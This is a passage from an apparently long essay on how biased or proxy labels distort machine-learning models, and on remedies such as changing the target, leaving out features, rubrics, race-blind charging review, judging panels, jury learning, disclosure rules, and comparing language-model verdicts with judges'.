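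A developer can't tell from the archive whether two groups have equal base rates, because a low rate of positive labels in group B might come from prejudice, a real difference or both. Blum and Stangl acknowledge that equal base rates won't be realistic everywhere, but they cite evidence that some settings come close, such as crimes that different groups commit about equally often despite very different arrest rates.

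Equalised odds is a stricter constraint and can do worse. It also requires equal false positive rates, so the model must accept the same share of undeserving people in each group. But the recorded labels count wrongly rejected members of B as undeserving. Equalised odds therefore excludes the best classifier in the example, which appears to accept 37% of the undeserving in B and only 20% in A.

Blum and Stangl also examine a simple form of reweighting, which gives positive labels in B enough weight to match the share of positives in A. It succeeds in this example, but it can fail if people are also missing from the data. Suppose a quarter of each group deserves acceptance and the features identify these people perfectly. Group B has 800 members, 200 of them deserving. Labellers reject 100 of the deserving, and 400 of the 600 undeserving never enter the dataset. That leaves 100 positive and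 300 negative labels, so a quarter of B's labels are positive, just as in A, and reweighting would change nothing. But half of the deserving have negative labels, and if labellers rejected slightly more of them, the model would reject them all. Training with the equal-opportunity constraint would still produce the right classifier.

### Changing the target

Sometimes the same records contain a better label. The best-known example is a health-care algorithm that used cost as a stand-in for need. Health systems used it to allocate limited places in programmes that give extra care to people with complex needs. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that Black patients were less likely to get a place than equally ill white patients, and that predicting a more direct measure of illness instead of cost made the selection more accurate and fairer. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but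 the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) summarises this research.

Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, later compared the Black and white patients whom each label would mark as high-risk to see how similar they were. For each group, they estimated how many examples a small neural network needs before it can compress and reconstruct the group's records well. If a label picks out similar patients in both groups, the two estimates should be about the same.

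The test used 1,024 patients, with equal numbers from each group. When the label was total cost, the estimates for high-risk Black and white patients differed by 0.47 on a scale where each point means a doubling, so one group needed about 1.4 times as many examples as the other. When the label was the number of active chronic conditions, the difference was no longer statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.16).

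This supports the change of label only indirectly. Similar records suggest that two groups of patients are equally ill but do not measure how ill they are, and the interval is still consistent with one group needing about 12% more examples. The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because a condition appears in the records only after a doctor has diagnosed it. Ceccon and colleagues cite research showing that poor medical care leads to underdiagnosis, so the new label may still understate need among Black patients, although by less than cost does.

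This correction is possible only if someone has recorded the better measure. Courts record whether a defendant returned to court, but a forum's log has no comparable record.

### Leaving features out

A developer who cannot replace a poor label can still choose which features to use. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that including every available feature, which they call the "kitchen sink" approach, can make a model worse when the label is a proxy. This approach is the usual advice, on the grounds that useful information helps and useless information does little harm.

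They use the example of predicting arrests as a stand-in for offending. Suppose that police catch 20% of offences in the north of a city and 2% in the south. In both areas, half of the people we are considering commit ten offences a year and the other half commit one, and nobody changes their habits. Now take only those who were arrested at least once last year:

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
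| Share who commit ten offences a year | 82% | 90% |
| Average offences next year | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| Chance of another arrest next year | 77% | 17% |

An arrest in the south is stronger evidence of frequent offending, because someone who offends once a year there will rarely get caught. Southerners with an arrest therefore offend slightly more than northerners with an arrest, but are much less likely to be arrested again. A model that uses neighbourhood will correctly predict more arrests in the north, but a judge who reads its score as the risk of offending will wrongly conclude that the northerners offend more. A model that ignores neighbourhood gives everyone with an arrest the same score, which in this case is closer to their actual rates of offending.

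Zanger-Tishler and colleagues generally recommend leaving out a feature if, among people who are alike on all the other features, it is correlated with the proxy and the real outcome in opposite directions. Leaving it out also helps if it predicts the proxy but has no connection with the real outcome. These rules assume that the prediction changes linearly with the feature. If the only error in the label is independent random noise, the usual advice to include more features generally holds.

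A developer can see how neighbourhood relates to arrests but not to offending. If people in the north really offended much more often, leaving out neighbourhood would discard useful information.

The researchers showed how much this matters in a test on 25,918 felony arrests made in a large American county between 2013 and 2019. Each record included the person's age, number of past arrests, later arrests and whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Nobody knew who had really reoffended, so the researchers simulated reoffending under a range of assumptions. They scored the models by AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who reoffended than to a randomly chosen person who didn't. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% is perfect.

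The arrest data were real, but which model did better depended on what the researchers assumed about reoffending. The model without location did better when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed districts were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age with the same number of past arrests, and the model with location did better when they assumed that these people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend.

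The researchers could check their results better on the health-care problem, because the data released by Obermeyer's team include both costs and illness. To protect patients, the released data are synthetic imitations of the real records. The researchers trained two models to predict future cost. One used 150 features, including race, sex, age and past spending, while the other used only the 128 that described current health. They then counted how many of the patients each model would have selected had at least three chronic diseases in the following year.

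Although both models learned from the same flawed label, the smaller one found more of these patients and selected more Black patients, regardless of how many places the programme had. Past spending predicts future spending well, partly because it reflects access to care. Without past spending, the smaller model had to estimate cost from illness, which was closer to what the programme needed.

### Restricting the inputs to a rubric

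Developers can easily delete a column from a table, but a job application or reference letter contains many small clues to the applicant's sex. Developers often convert such documents into embeddings, long lists of numbers that a language model produces so that similar texts get similar lists. No single number in the list stands for the applicant's sex, so it isn't obvious what to delete.

Isley and colleagues studied this problem with 1,112 real applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each one from 4 to 20, and the researchers treated these scores as correct. They then made biased copies of the scores by adding up to about 2.5 points for men and subtracting the same amount for women, with some random variation. They trained models on the biased scores, admitted the top 20% of applicants by predicted score, and used the original scores to judge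 the quality of the class.

The embeddings revealed the applicant's gender almost perfectly, with an AUC of 99.6%. The effect on admissions follows from a formula that Isley and colleagues derive:

bias = bias without the injection + 2b × s

Here b is the number of points added for men and subtracted for women, and s is how much rewriting a female-sounding application to sound male raises the model's estimate of the chance that the applicant is male. With embeddings, s was 0.91, so an injected gap of 5 points adds about 4.6 points to the difference between the two versions of an application. At that level of bias, the model admitted almost no women, and the quality of the class fell because weaker men took the places of stronger women.

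The researchers tried to remove clues to gender by replacing names with placeholders and "he" or "she" with "they", and by neutralising other signs such as membership of a sorority. The AUC for gender fell only to 81.3%, because the embeddings still captured subtler patterns in the text. A common audit swaps the names and pronouns in an application and checks whether the score changes. A model that scores redacted text passes this audit because redaction removes the swapped words, but it can still mark down women through patterns that the auditor didn't change.

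Isley and colleagues instead built a rubric, a list of things that admissions officers said they care about. It has 396 items, of which 335 come from transcripts, 39 from recommendation letters, 14 from essays and 8 from CVs. The items include marks in particular courses, the strength of a recommendation and the clarity of the applicant's writing. A language model scored every application on each item, and a prediction model then learned from the biased scores how much weight to give each item.

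| What the model sees | AUC for predicting gender |
|---|---|
| Embeddings of the full application | 99.6% |
| Embeddings after redaction | 81.3% |
| Rubric scores | 61.7% |

Rewriting an application to change the applicant's apparent gender barely changed the rubric model's predictions, however large the injected bias. Of the methods tested, the rubric model admitted the classes with the best gender balance and the highest original scores. Its admitted students' earlier grades and standardised test results were competitive with those of the other methods, but not always the best.

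The researchers also gave a model both the rubric and the embeddings. It predicted the biased scores better than the rubric alone did, but the original scores worse, so a developer with only the biased scores would have chosen the wrong model. The extra information mainly helped the model to reproduce the bias, much as neighbourhood can help a model to predict arrests.

Two other remedies had unwanted side effects. Removing everything correlated with gender from the embeddings pushed the model towards admitting men and women in proportion to their numbers, which penalises whichever group has the stronger applicants. Averaging the predictions for the male and female versions of each application led the model to admit fewer women than the rubric did. Averaging removed the slight advantage women had before the injection but did not supply the relevant facts that the embeddings had probably missed.

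The rubric fails when the bias rewards one of its items. In another test, the researchers added points for applicants with degrees in business, economics or engineering, most of whom were men, and subtracted points from everyone else. Degree subject is a rubric item, so the model learned to overvalue it. Changing the apparent gender still had almost no effect, so a name-swapping audit would not have detected the problem. The rubric model also still admitted more women than the embedding model, but the quality of its classes fell as the bias grew and eventually dropped below that of the embedding model's classes.

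The main experiment also suits the rubric unusually well, because the researchers based the rubric on the officers' own scoring guide, revised it when early predictions differed sharply from the officers' judgements, and then used the officers' scores as the right answers. An institution whose experts can't explain what they look for, or whose official criteria are themselves unfair, would probably get a worse result. The researchers did get a similar result when they used first-year grades in quantitative courses as the right answers, although they had these grades only for students who had enrolled.

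A rubric for the forum's rule on threats might ask whether a post mentions harm, addresses a particular person or refers to a time and place. These resemble the factual questions that Balagopalan and colleagues asked about comments, but here a model learns from past verdicts how much each answer should count, so no one has to write an if-then rule. The post about Thursday's meeting would still be hard to label correctly if the rubric had no item for implied threats.

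### Injected bias and real bias

When researchers add bias to a dataset on purpose, they know how large it is and whom it affects, they can change one thing at a time, and they can check the results against the original labels. In a real archive, prejudiced labels, people missing from the records and features that reveal a person's group usually occur together, so nobody can tell how much damage each one does.

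Ceccon and colleagues used this advantage to separate the three causes. In seven datasets, including two collections of medical images, they changed positive labels to negative for members of a disadvantaged group, removed some or all of that group from the training data, and varied how easily other features revealed who belonged to it. They left the test data unchanged. Having few members of the group in the training data did less harm than people usually assume. Biased labels did more harm, especially when other features revealed group membership. Collecting more examples from the group is therefore unlikely to solve the problem if the same people label them. The finding also supports the idea behind the rubric, which hides group membership from the model.

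But the original labels may still contain bias that the researchers did not add. One of the seven datasets concerns recidivism, and Ceccon and colleagues themselves point out that policing patterns distort crime data. A correction that removed some of that older bias would get a lower score for doing so.

The researchers also choose the form of the bias, and real prejudice may take another. In Isley and colleagues' main experiment, the bonus for being a man didn't depend on anything else in the application. A real assessor might forgive weak grades in a man but not in a woman, or might value hobbies that are more common among men. Such prejudice would change how much the recorded scores reward particular achievements, and the test with degree subjects shows that a rubric offers less protection against this.

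*Real-life performance of fairness interventions*, a 2023 paper by Daphne Lenders and Toon Calders, argues that simulated data are unlikely to capture the complexity and noise of real decisions. The researchers therefore made a dataset in which the bias came from people, described in their 2022 paper *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML*. They started from existing records of school pupils' habits, free time and exam results, then gave participants limited information about each pupil and asked them to predict the grade. The researchers expected bias against boys because of stereotypes of boys as lazy and immature, and a preliminary study confirmed it.

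The real exam results serve as the fair labels. Lenders and Calders reason that every pupil got a chance to show what they could do, unlike rejected job applicants. The dataset therefore avoids the problem of selective labels.

Defrance and colleagues used these data to show that fairer models scored worse against the guesses but better against the real results. Adriaensen and colleagues found a similar reversal with their own method, which lets a developer write an assumed bias into a small program. It appeared worse than the alternatives when tested against the guesses but beat them on the real results. It also came close to the real difference between boys' and girls' pass rates, which would have been erased by forcing the two rates to be equal. Because both papers rely on the same 856 pupils, their agreement is weaker evidence than two separate datasets would provide.

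The participants were also unlike most decision-makers. According to Adriaensen and colleagues, the researchers had primed them, which probably made the bias stronger. Prejudice was not the only reason for wrong guesses, since a few facts about someone's habits are a poor guide to their exam performance. The participants' guesses could later be checked against exam results, whereas a similar dataset of moral or legal verdicts would need people to judge the same cases again under better conditions.

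## Trials of better conditions for human judgement

Balagopalan and colleagues recommend collecting verdicts in idealised settings, where people judge under better conditions, instead of reusing old decisions or relying on factual labels, which they think only look objective. They did not test this proposal or say what such a setting would contain. Philosophers have described an ideal judge in more detail, and researchers have tried several of the practical steps separately.

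### What makes a judge ideal

John Rawls, in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), describes a "competent judge" who could be a real person. This judge has at least average intelligence, knows the facts of the case, listens to reasons on both sides, tries to allow for their own prejudices, and can sympathise with the interests at stake. Rawls also sets conditions for the judgement. The judge must not stand to gain or suffer from it, and must have looked into the facts carefully and given everyone concerned a fair chance to speak. The judge must also feel certain, and other competent judges must tend to agree.

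Many of the labels discussed so far fail these conditions. A moderator who loses pay for missing a threat has a stake in the answer, and Reddit's voters hear only one side of a quarrel. But Rawls also wanted judgements that people reach without consciously applying a moral principle, because he planned to use those judgements to test principles. That condition doesn't suit rule enforcement, since a moderator is supposed to apply the forum's rule.

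Roderick Firth's *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952) describes an imaginary observer who knows every non-moral fact and can vividly imagine all of them at once. The observer has no personal interest in the case and no feelings about the particular people in it, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. Firth uses this observer to explain what moral words mean. On his account, to call an act wrong is to say that any such observer would react to it in a certain way. No real person fits the description, but it shows which changes to the conditions for judgement would be improvements, such as more facts and less personal involvement. Richard Brandt objected that two ideal observers might still disagree, in which case even perfect conditions would not always produce a single correct label.

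Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Joshua Skorburg apply the idea to AI in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (2021), using kidney allocation as their example. They propose modelling people's moral judgements and then correcting for ignorance, confusion and bias, which are common sources of error. The model should predict what people would say without these influences, which may differ from what they said when surveyed.

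One objection is that somebody has to decide what counts as an error. Suppose a developer hides defendants' poverty from the people labelling theft cases, because knowing about it might prejudice them. Some labellers may believe that stealing food out of need is less serious than stealing it for fun. By hiding the poverty, the developer takes a position on that moral question while presenting the decision as quality control.

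One reply is to take the standard from the people making the judgements. Participants in the kidney studies said which facts about patients should count before they chose between patients. If people say that race should make no difference, but it affects their choices, then removing its effect corrects them by their own standard. Ordinary conditions aren't neutral either, because a platform that allows 19 seconds per post has also chosen which considerations will influence the verdict. Using people's own standard works well when they disown the prejudice, but not when they endorse it or disagree about whether a fact is relevant. An institution or a legislature then has to decide, as California's legislature did about race in criminal charging.

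### Hiding race from prosecutors

After an arrest, an American prosecutor decides whether to charge the suspect, often relying mainly on the written police report. In *Blind Justice*, Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues (2021) describe software that hides clues to race in these reports, and they tested it in the district attorney's office of a large county. The software replaces mentions of race, hair and eye colour, names, places and police officers' names with labels such as "[Victim 1]", so a reader can still follow who did what. It keeps the word "black" when it describes a jacket, and it keeps people's sex, which can help a prosecutor judge whether a fight was one-sided.

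Each prosecutor first read the masked report and recorded a preliminary decision. A day or two later, they saw the whole file, including any photographs and video, and made the final decision. Anyone who changed their mind had to explain why in writing.

The masking hid suspects' race fairly well, though some clues remained. A member of the research team read pairs of masked reports, one of which involved a Black suspect, and identified that report about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the equivalent measure for models (AUC), a model given only the alleged offence scored 63%, one given the masked report and basic case details scored 75%, and one given the full file scored 92%. The alleged offence is therefore one of the remaining clues, and a prosecutor has to know it.

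| Suspect's group | Charged, with masked review | Charged, without masked review |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 52% | 56% |
| Hispanic | 68% | 51% |
| White | 55% | 49% |
| Asian | 47% | 53% |
| All | 57% | 52% |

These are final decisions, and just over 400 cases had a masked review. The comparison wasn't fully randomised, because although software chose up to 20 cases a day at random, a supervisor could reassign them and prosecutors could skip the masked review. After adjusting for differences between the cases, the researchers estimated that masking multiplied the odds of a charge by 0.9 (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 1.4), which is not a significant effect. They describe the differences in the table as generally small, but the gap for Hispanic suspects is 17 points. That gap may be due to the mix of cases, since the adjusted results are compatible with no difference, but they don't rule out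 a real effect.

The office may also have had little prejudice to remove. The researchers found no significant racial difference in its charging rates over the six years before the pilot, after adjusting for the details of the cases. The pilot therefore shows that an office can run masked reviews, but not how well they reduce prejudice.

The preliminary decisions are more informative for anyone using them as labels. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues report preliminary and final decisions for 416 cases. Prosecutors changed their minds in 144 of these (35%). They dropped 95 cases they had at first wanted to charge, and charged 49 they had at first wanted to drop. The researchers suggest that prosecutors may be harsher when a report contains no names, may expect the full file to be more incriminating than it is, or may choose "charge" when unsure to avoid having to justify a later switch from dismissal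 to charge.

A developer would have to choose between two imperfect labels. The prosecutor made the preliminary decision without knowing the suspect's race, but also without seeing the video. The final decision took everything into account, possibly including race. A labelling project could come closer to the verdict of a fully informed judge who doesn't know the suspect's race, because it has no deadline for charging anyone and could pay somebody to describe the video in neutral words.

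Blinding can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues cite hiring research in which anonymous CVs led to more interviews for women and minorities, but the benefit disappeared once employers met the candidates. Other research suggests that some employers make allowances for a weakness in a minority applicant's record, which they can't do when applications are anonymous.

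A much larger trial could show whether masking reduces racial differences in charging. *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko, 2023), a trial registration with the same main title, plans to randomly assign 49,000 cases at five sites to masked or ordinary review. It assumes that prosecutors charge Black and Hispanic people 2.75 percentage points more often than others, and that masking removes 90% of the difference. Under these assumptions, the trial would still have only an 81% chance of detecting the reduction. The pilot had only about 400 masked cases, so it could easily have missed a reduction of this size. The registration gives January 2025 as the start date and lists no results.

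### California's version

A 2022 California law requires prosecutors to carry out masked reviews from 1 January 2025. Legislators acted after pilots in San Francisco and Yolo County, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *Blind charging*, the page of the research group that developed the software.

The law requires less masking than the pilot used. The California Department of Justice's *Race-Blind Charging Guidelines* (2024) require prosecutors' offices to hide only stated race or ethnicity, names, and skin colour. Hiding indirect clues is optional, and the guidelines' own sample of a masked report leaves in a suspect's "long black hair". An office could also leave in the neighbourhood, which the pilot removed. The pilot's figures on how well race was hidden therefore don't apply to an office that does only what the law requires.

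The law also exempts some crimes, and prosecutors' offices have introduced masked review at different speeds. The San Bernardino County District Attorney started with one police agency's cases, and only those in which the suspect was not in custody. So a developer can't assume that a California charging decision made after January 2025 began with a masked review.

Counties must collect data on both decisions, any changes between them and the suspects' race. This should eventually produce a large set of cases with two labels each, which is rare. But the California Department of Justice requires counties to give researchers only the anonymised data, not the police reports. Researchers will be able to study how often prosecutors change their decisions, and for which suspects, but they can't use the data to train a model that reads case files.

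*Draft Proposed Decision*, a May 2026 document by the staff of California's Commission on State Mandates, concludes that the law requires prosecutors' offices to redact only the narrative part of the police report, which someone other than the prosecutor wrote. *Justice without Sight?*, an article on the law, objects that blinding can't undo what happened before the case reached the prosecutor. Blinding protects a label against the prejudice of the person who supplies it, but not against prejudice in the file. If an officer describes the same gesture as "nervous" in one suspect and "aggressive" in another, the masked report will still contain the difference.

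### More judges, and better-qualified ones

Asking several people about each case helps most when they make different mistakes. Suppose that each judge's error has variance σ², and that the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ (rho). The error of the average of n judges then has variance

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If the judges' errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), the typical error of their average shrinks towards zero as the number of judges, n, grows. If ρ is 0.3, five judges reduce the typical error by about a third, twenty reduce it by 42%, and no number of judges can reduce it by more than 45%. The remaining error comes from mistakes the judges share, such as those caused by a common prejudice or a misleading file. Recruiting people with different backgrounds may lower ρ. Letting them talk before they answer is likely to raise it, which is a reason to collect independent verdicts first.

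Five judges per case would be more than many developers pay for. Balagopalan and colleagues point out that many large, widely used datasets have only a handful of labels per item.

A majority vote can discard something that only one specialist noticed. Jonathan Krause and colleagues at Google studied this using photographs of the eyes of people with diabetes in *Grader Variability and the Importance of Reference Standards* (2018). Three retinal specialists graded each photograph independently, then discussed any disagreement until they settled on one answer. More than a third of the differences between their initial majority vote and their final answer came from microaneurysms, tiny bulges in blood vessels, that the majority had missed. A majority vote of ordinary ophthalmologists found 84% of the cases that the specialists finally classed as moderate or worse disease.

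Krause and colleagues tuned an existing model on a fairly small set of these carefully agreed grades instead of relabelling their whole training set. The model's AUC for moderate or worse disease rose from 93.4% to 98.6%. They also switched to sharper images, so better labels don't explain the whole improvement. Still, the result suggests that a developer with a limited budget can get good value from a few expensive labels.

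A microaneurysm is either there or not, and one specialist can point it out to another. Lawyers who disagree about whether a law covers implied threats have nothing similar to point to. The German prosecutors in Zufall and colleagues' experiment agreed well about hateful posts, so their labels are good for predicting what prosecutors will do. Their agreement is weaker evidence that they were right, because people with the same training may make the same mistakes.

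### What discussion can settle

Discussion works well when one side has made a mistake that the other can explain. Quanze Chen, Jonathan Bragg and colleagues tested this with *Cicero* (2019), a system that pairs online workers who gave different answers and lets them argue by text. In one task, workers decided whether a sentence stated a particular fact about someone, such as where they had lived. Arguing raised the average worker's accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points in an earlier system that allowed less interaction. The researchers could measure accuracy because the questions had accepted answers.

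Mike Schaekermann and colleagues included a more subjective task in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (2018). Groups of workers discussed cases on which they had disagreed, and could finish without agreeing. Whether they agreed depended on how divided they were at the start, why they disagreed, and how much and how well they discussed the case. A worker who has overlooked a sentence can be shown it, but two workers who have read the same sentence and understand a vague category differently may need a clearer definition.

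Discussion can also change verdicts without correcting any mistake. In *Deliberating About Dollars* (2000), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Daniel Kahneman report on more than 500 mock juries, with over 3,000 members, who decided how much a company should pay as punishment. Juries tended to award more than their median member had wanted beforehand. In 27% of juries, the award was at least as high as the highest figure any member had chosen alone. When jurors rated how severe the punishment should be instead of naming a sum, discussion made high ratings higher and low ratings lower. The researchers' explanation for the rise in awards is that arguments for a larger sum are more persuasive than arguments for a smaller one, which is no reason to think the larger sum is more just.

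It can also be hard to tell whether discussion caused a change. Alderman and colleagues developed guidance on health datasets with the Delphi method (unrelated to the model called Delphi), in which experts vote and comment separately over several rounds. Participants voted out none of the proposed items in three online rounds. A two-day meeting of 26 people then removed three items and added one. The voting rule had also changed, so the difference may not be due to face-to-face discussion. Online, an item stayed unless at least 75% of voters wanted to exclude it, whereas at the meeting it needed at least 70% in favour. An item with 60% support would have survived online and failed at the meeting even without discussion.

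### Whose verdicts count

When discussion doesn't end a disagreement, the label depends on who took part. Mitchell Gordon and colleagues make the choice of participants explicit in *Jury Learning* (2022). Their system learns to predict how each annotator in a dataset would label a new comment. A developer specifies a jury, for example twelve people of whom half are women. The system picks annotators who fit the description, predicts their labels and combines those labels. It repeats this with many juries of the same composition and reports a typical result.

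In an invented example, 70% of the people in a group that is often harassed would call a post a threat, but only 30% of everyone else would. If the group makes up a tenth of the annotators, 34% of all annotators see a threat, and a majority vote keeps the post up. On a twelve-person jury with seven members from the group, the expected share is 53%, and the typical jury leans towards removing the post. The result changes because the developer has decided that the people most likely to be targets should have more say, not because any annotator has changed their mind.

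Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose juries for their own communities. The juries were more diverse than the pool of annotators, and they changed 14% of the classifications. This shows that the choice of jury matters in practice, but not that the new classifications were better, since the juries define what counts as correct.

The jurors are also only predictions based on quick answers that people gave to other comments, so they can't be swayed by new evidence or by one another. If a group has few annotators, the system has little data for predicting its members' answers, and those few annotators end up representing the whole group. Jury learning therefore addresses fair representation, which is one part of the ideal, but not ignorance or haste.

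### From a contested file to a label

The forum post from the start, "Come to Thursday's meeting and see what happens to you," shows how the steps fit together. The details and numbers are invented.

A clerk who will not vote prepares the file, which includes the whole thread but not the author's name, photograph, neighbourhood or record of earlier warnings from moderators. Leaving out the record is debatable, because a history of threats is evidence of what the author meant, so the clerk notes the decision in the file. The clerk can't remove the author's dialect without rewriting the words that people have to judge.

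Seven people with no connection to the forum read its rule against threats of violence and then the file. Each privately gives a verdict and a reason. Four say the post breaks the rule and three say it doesn't. Of those three, one thinks the author meant that the other member would lose the vote on the building project, another thinks the rule covers only explicit threats, and the third sees nothing violent in the thread.

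In the discussion, somebody points out that two days earlier the author wrote that the same member "needs a slap". The third person had missed this. All seven then vote again, privately so that nobody gives in just to end the meeting, and the result is five to two.

One of the two remaining dissenters disagrees with the majority about whether the rule covers implied threats. The forum's owners can settle that by rewriting the rule, and the panel could then vote again. The other disagrees about what the author meant by "see what happens", which nobody can determine from the thread alone.

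The dataset should keep both votes and the reasons, not just the word "violation". A developer can then train a model to predict 5/7, or 0.71, for posts like this one, and decide separately what share should be enough to remove a post. As with the Reddit votes, so few verdicts give only a rough idea of how a larger group would divide. For the first vote of four to three, a 95% confidence interval runs from 18% to 90%. The model therefore has to learn from the pattern across many files. It would also help to have some panels vote twice without a discussion, since people sometimes change their moral answers from one day to the next anyway.

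Balagopalan and colleagues paid about five cents per label, which allows a rough comparison of costs. They aimed for at least $12 an hour, so a label took at most about 15 seconds. Suppose each panel member spends 10 minutes reading and writing and 15 minutes in discussion.

| Method | Time | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|
| One crowd label | 15 seconds | $0.05 |
| Twenty crowd labels | 5 minutes in total | $1 |
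| Panel of seven at $12 an hour | 2 hours 55 minutes in total | $35 |
| Panel of seven at $100 an hour | 2 hours 55 minutes in total | $292 |

The panel costs 700 times as much as one crowd label, even if its members are paid at crowd workers' rates and the cost of recruiting people and preparing files is left out. Panels for all 2,000 items in one of the researchers' four datasets would cost $70,000, about three times what they spent on labels for all four.

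Using panels only for the 600 or so items in the test set would cost $21,000. This may be the best use of the money, because a flawed test can lead a developer to reject the better model. The developer could instead get five crowd verdicts on every item for $500 and send only the contested items to a panel. If a fifth of the items are contested, the panels would cost $14,000. But five people who share a prejudice will agree, so some of the worst labels would never reach a panel. Sending panels 100 randomly chosen items on which the crowd agreed would show how often this happens, and would cost another $3,500.

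### Disclosing how labels were made

Someone who buys or audits a model can't tell from binary labels alone whether they came from a panel or from 15-second answers. Balagopalan and colleagues found a few documented cases of developers using factual labels to judge violations, such as breaches of a dress code on building sites and of online exam rules. They strongly suspect this is standard practice, but say developers disclose too little for anyone to prove it.

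They recommend that developers publish the exact questions they asked annotators, state which uses the labels are suited to, and describe the test set. A developer who trained a model on factual labels should warn that it may do worse at judging violations. Users should ask for this information if it is missing, and test the model on verdicts collected for the setting where they plan to use it. The researchers doubt that voluntary disclosure will be enough, because ready-made labels are so cheap, and say regulation may be necessary.

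STANDING Together, the guidance by Alderman and colleagues, is the most detailed of these proposals, though it covers only health data. Of its 29 recommendations, 18 concern what a dataset's compilers should document. They should say where the data came from, why it was collected, what has been modified, and how collection and processing might introduce bias. They should also disclose any limitation they aren't sure matters. The reasoning is that users can detect some faults themselves, but only the compilers know about others. A court or forum could follow most of this advice unchanged, but doing so is voluntary unless a funder or regulator requires it.

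Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties on developers of "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, lending, welfare, policing and the courts. Developers must manage how they collect and label data, state their assumptions about what the data measure, and check for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. A developer who uses arrests to predict offending would have to state the assumption that arrests measure offending. The act also requires technical documentation of the labelling procedures, but mainly for the authorities rather than the people the system judges. Ordinary content moderation isn't on the high-risk list, so these duties wouldn't apply to our forum.

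These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation dated 8 July 2026, amended the act and set a new timetable. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm summary, explains that this timetable covers the first three sections of the act's chapter on high-risk systems, including Article 10 in the second section. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the act's Annex III, such as hiring and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

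The delay happened partly because the technical standards were late. A developer who follows an official standard can presume compliance with the corresponding part of the act. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Ceccon and colleagues complained in 2025 that the rules did not define how developers should detect and reduce bias in practice. The standards that might define this are still in development.

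## Comparisons of verdicts from language models and from people

Seven-person panels cost too much for most labelling projects, but a language model can read the same rule and the same thread in seconds. The developer puts both into a prompt and asks whether the post breaks the rule, and the model returns a verdict with reasons. The model can then judge every new post itself, or label a few thousand posts for training a smaller, cheaper classifier. The developer asks the model the same question that people are asked for an elicited verdict, but no person judges the post.

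Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, published in 2025, start from a "constitution", a written list of principles for what is and isn't allowed. It allows a recipe for mustard, for example, but not one for mustard gas. A language model writes many example requests and answers for each category, and the company trains filters on them. As with the short scenarios in ETHICS, the label is chosen before the example is written, so an example that doesn't fit its category gets the wrong label.

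CoPE, a content-labelling model from the same year, takes a policy and a text and returns a label. Its developers trained it on the same texts under conflicting policies, so it had to use the policy to get the labels right. A forum that changes its rule could in principle give such a model the new wording instead of collecting new labels.

Researchers have to give models and people the same cases to find out how far their verdicts differ. The most detailed comparisons come from law.

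### One appeal, three kinds of judge

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave American federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal based on a real case from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. An army chief had supported a force that attacked civilians, and a trial court had convicted him of aiding the force's crimes. The legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he had directed his help specifically at those crimes.

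The researchers varied the precedent and the defendant. Some judges received an earlier ruling that no such proof was necessary, which supported the conviction, and others received one that required it, which supported reversal. Neither ruling was binding. The defendant was either a Croat who regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse.

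The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but the rates at which they upheld the conviction differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's character. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy but not the defendants' characters. Spamann and Klöhn (2024) gave the case to 91 law students in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* and found that precedent affected the students' decisions but sympathy for the defendant did not.

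Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, put the same appeal to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already old when the study appeared. They ran it 25 times on each of the four versions. The trial judgment and the precedents were too long for it, so it worked from its own summaries of them, whereas the judges had the full texts. Posner and Saran report the differences between the groups and the sizes of the effects, which imply these rates:

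| Precedent supports | Defendant | Judges upholding conviction | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Sympathetic | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Conviction | Unsympathetic | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Reversal | Sympathetic | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Reversal | Unsympathetic | 88% | 61% | 72% |

GPT-4o upheld the conviction in 98% of runs when the precedent supported doing so and in 76% when the precedent favoured reversal, a significant difference. The defendant's character had no significant effect. The students responded more strongly than the model to the change in precedent, and Posner and Saran suspect that the model leans towards affirming.

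The judges' results are shakier than the headline suggests, because there were only 31 judges, or about eight per row. Nearly all of the sympathy effect comes from the first row. When the precedent supported reversal, judges treated the two defendants almost alike. They also upheld the sympathetic man's conviction twice as often when the precedent was against it as when the precedent was for it, which makes no sense on any theory of judging. Posner and Saran call this an anomaly and put it down to the small sample. (Posner and Saran's pooled figures imply that the judges upheld the sympathetic man's conviction 56% of the time and the unsympathetic man's 93%, a gap of 37 points, less than the 45 in the original abstract.)

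The 100 runs show how consistently one model behaves when its random sampling varies. They aren't equivalent to 100 judges, because a misreading built into the model could appear in every run.

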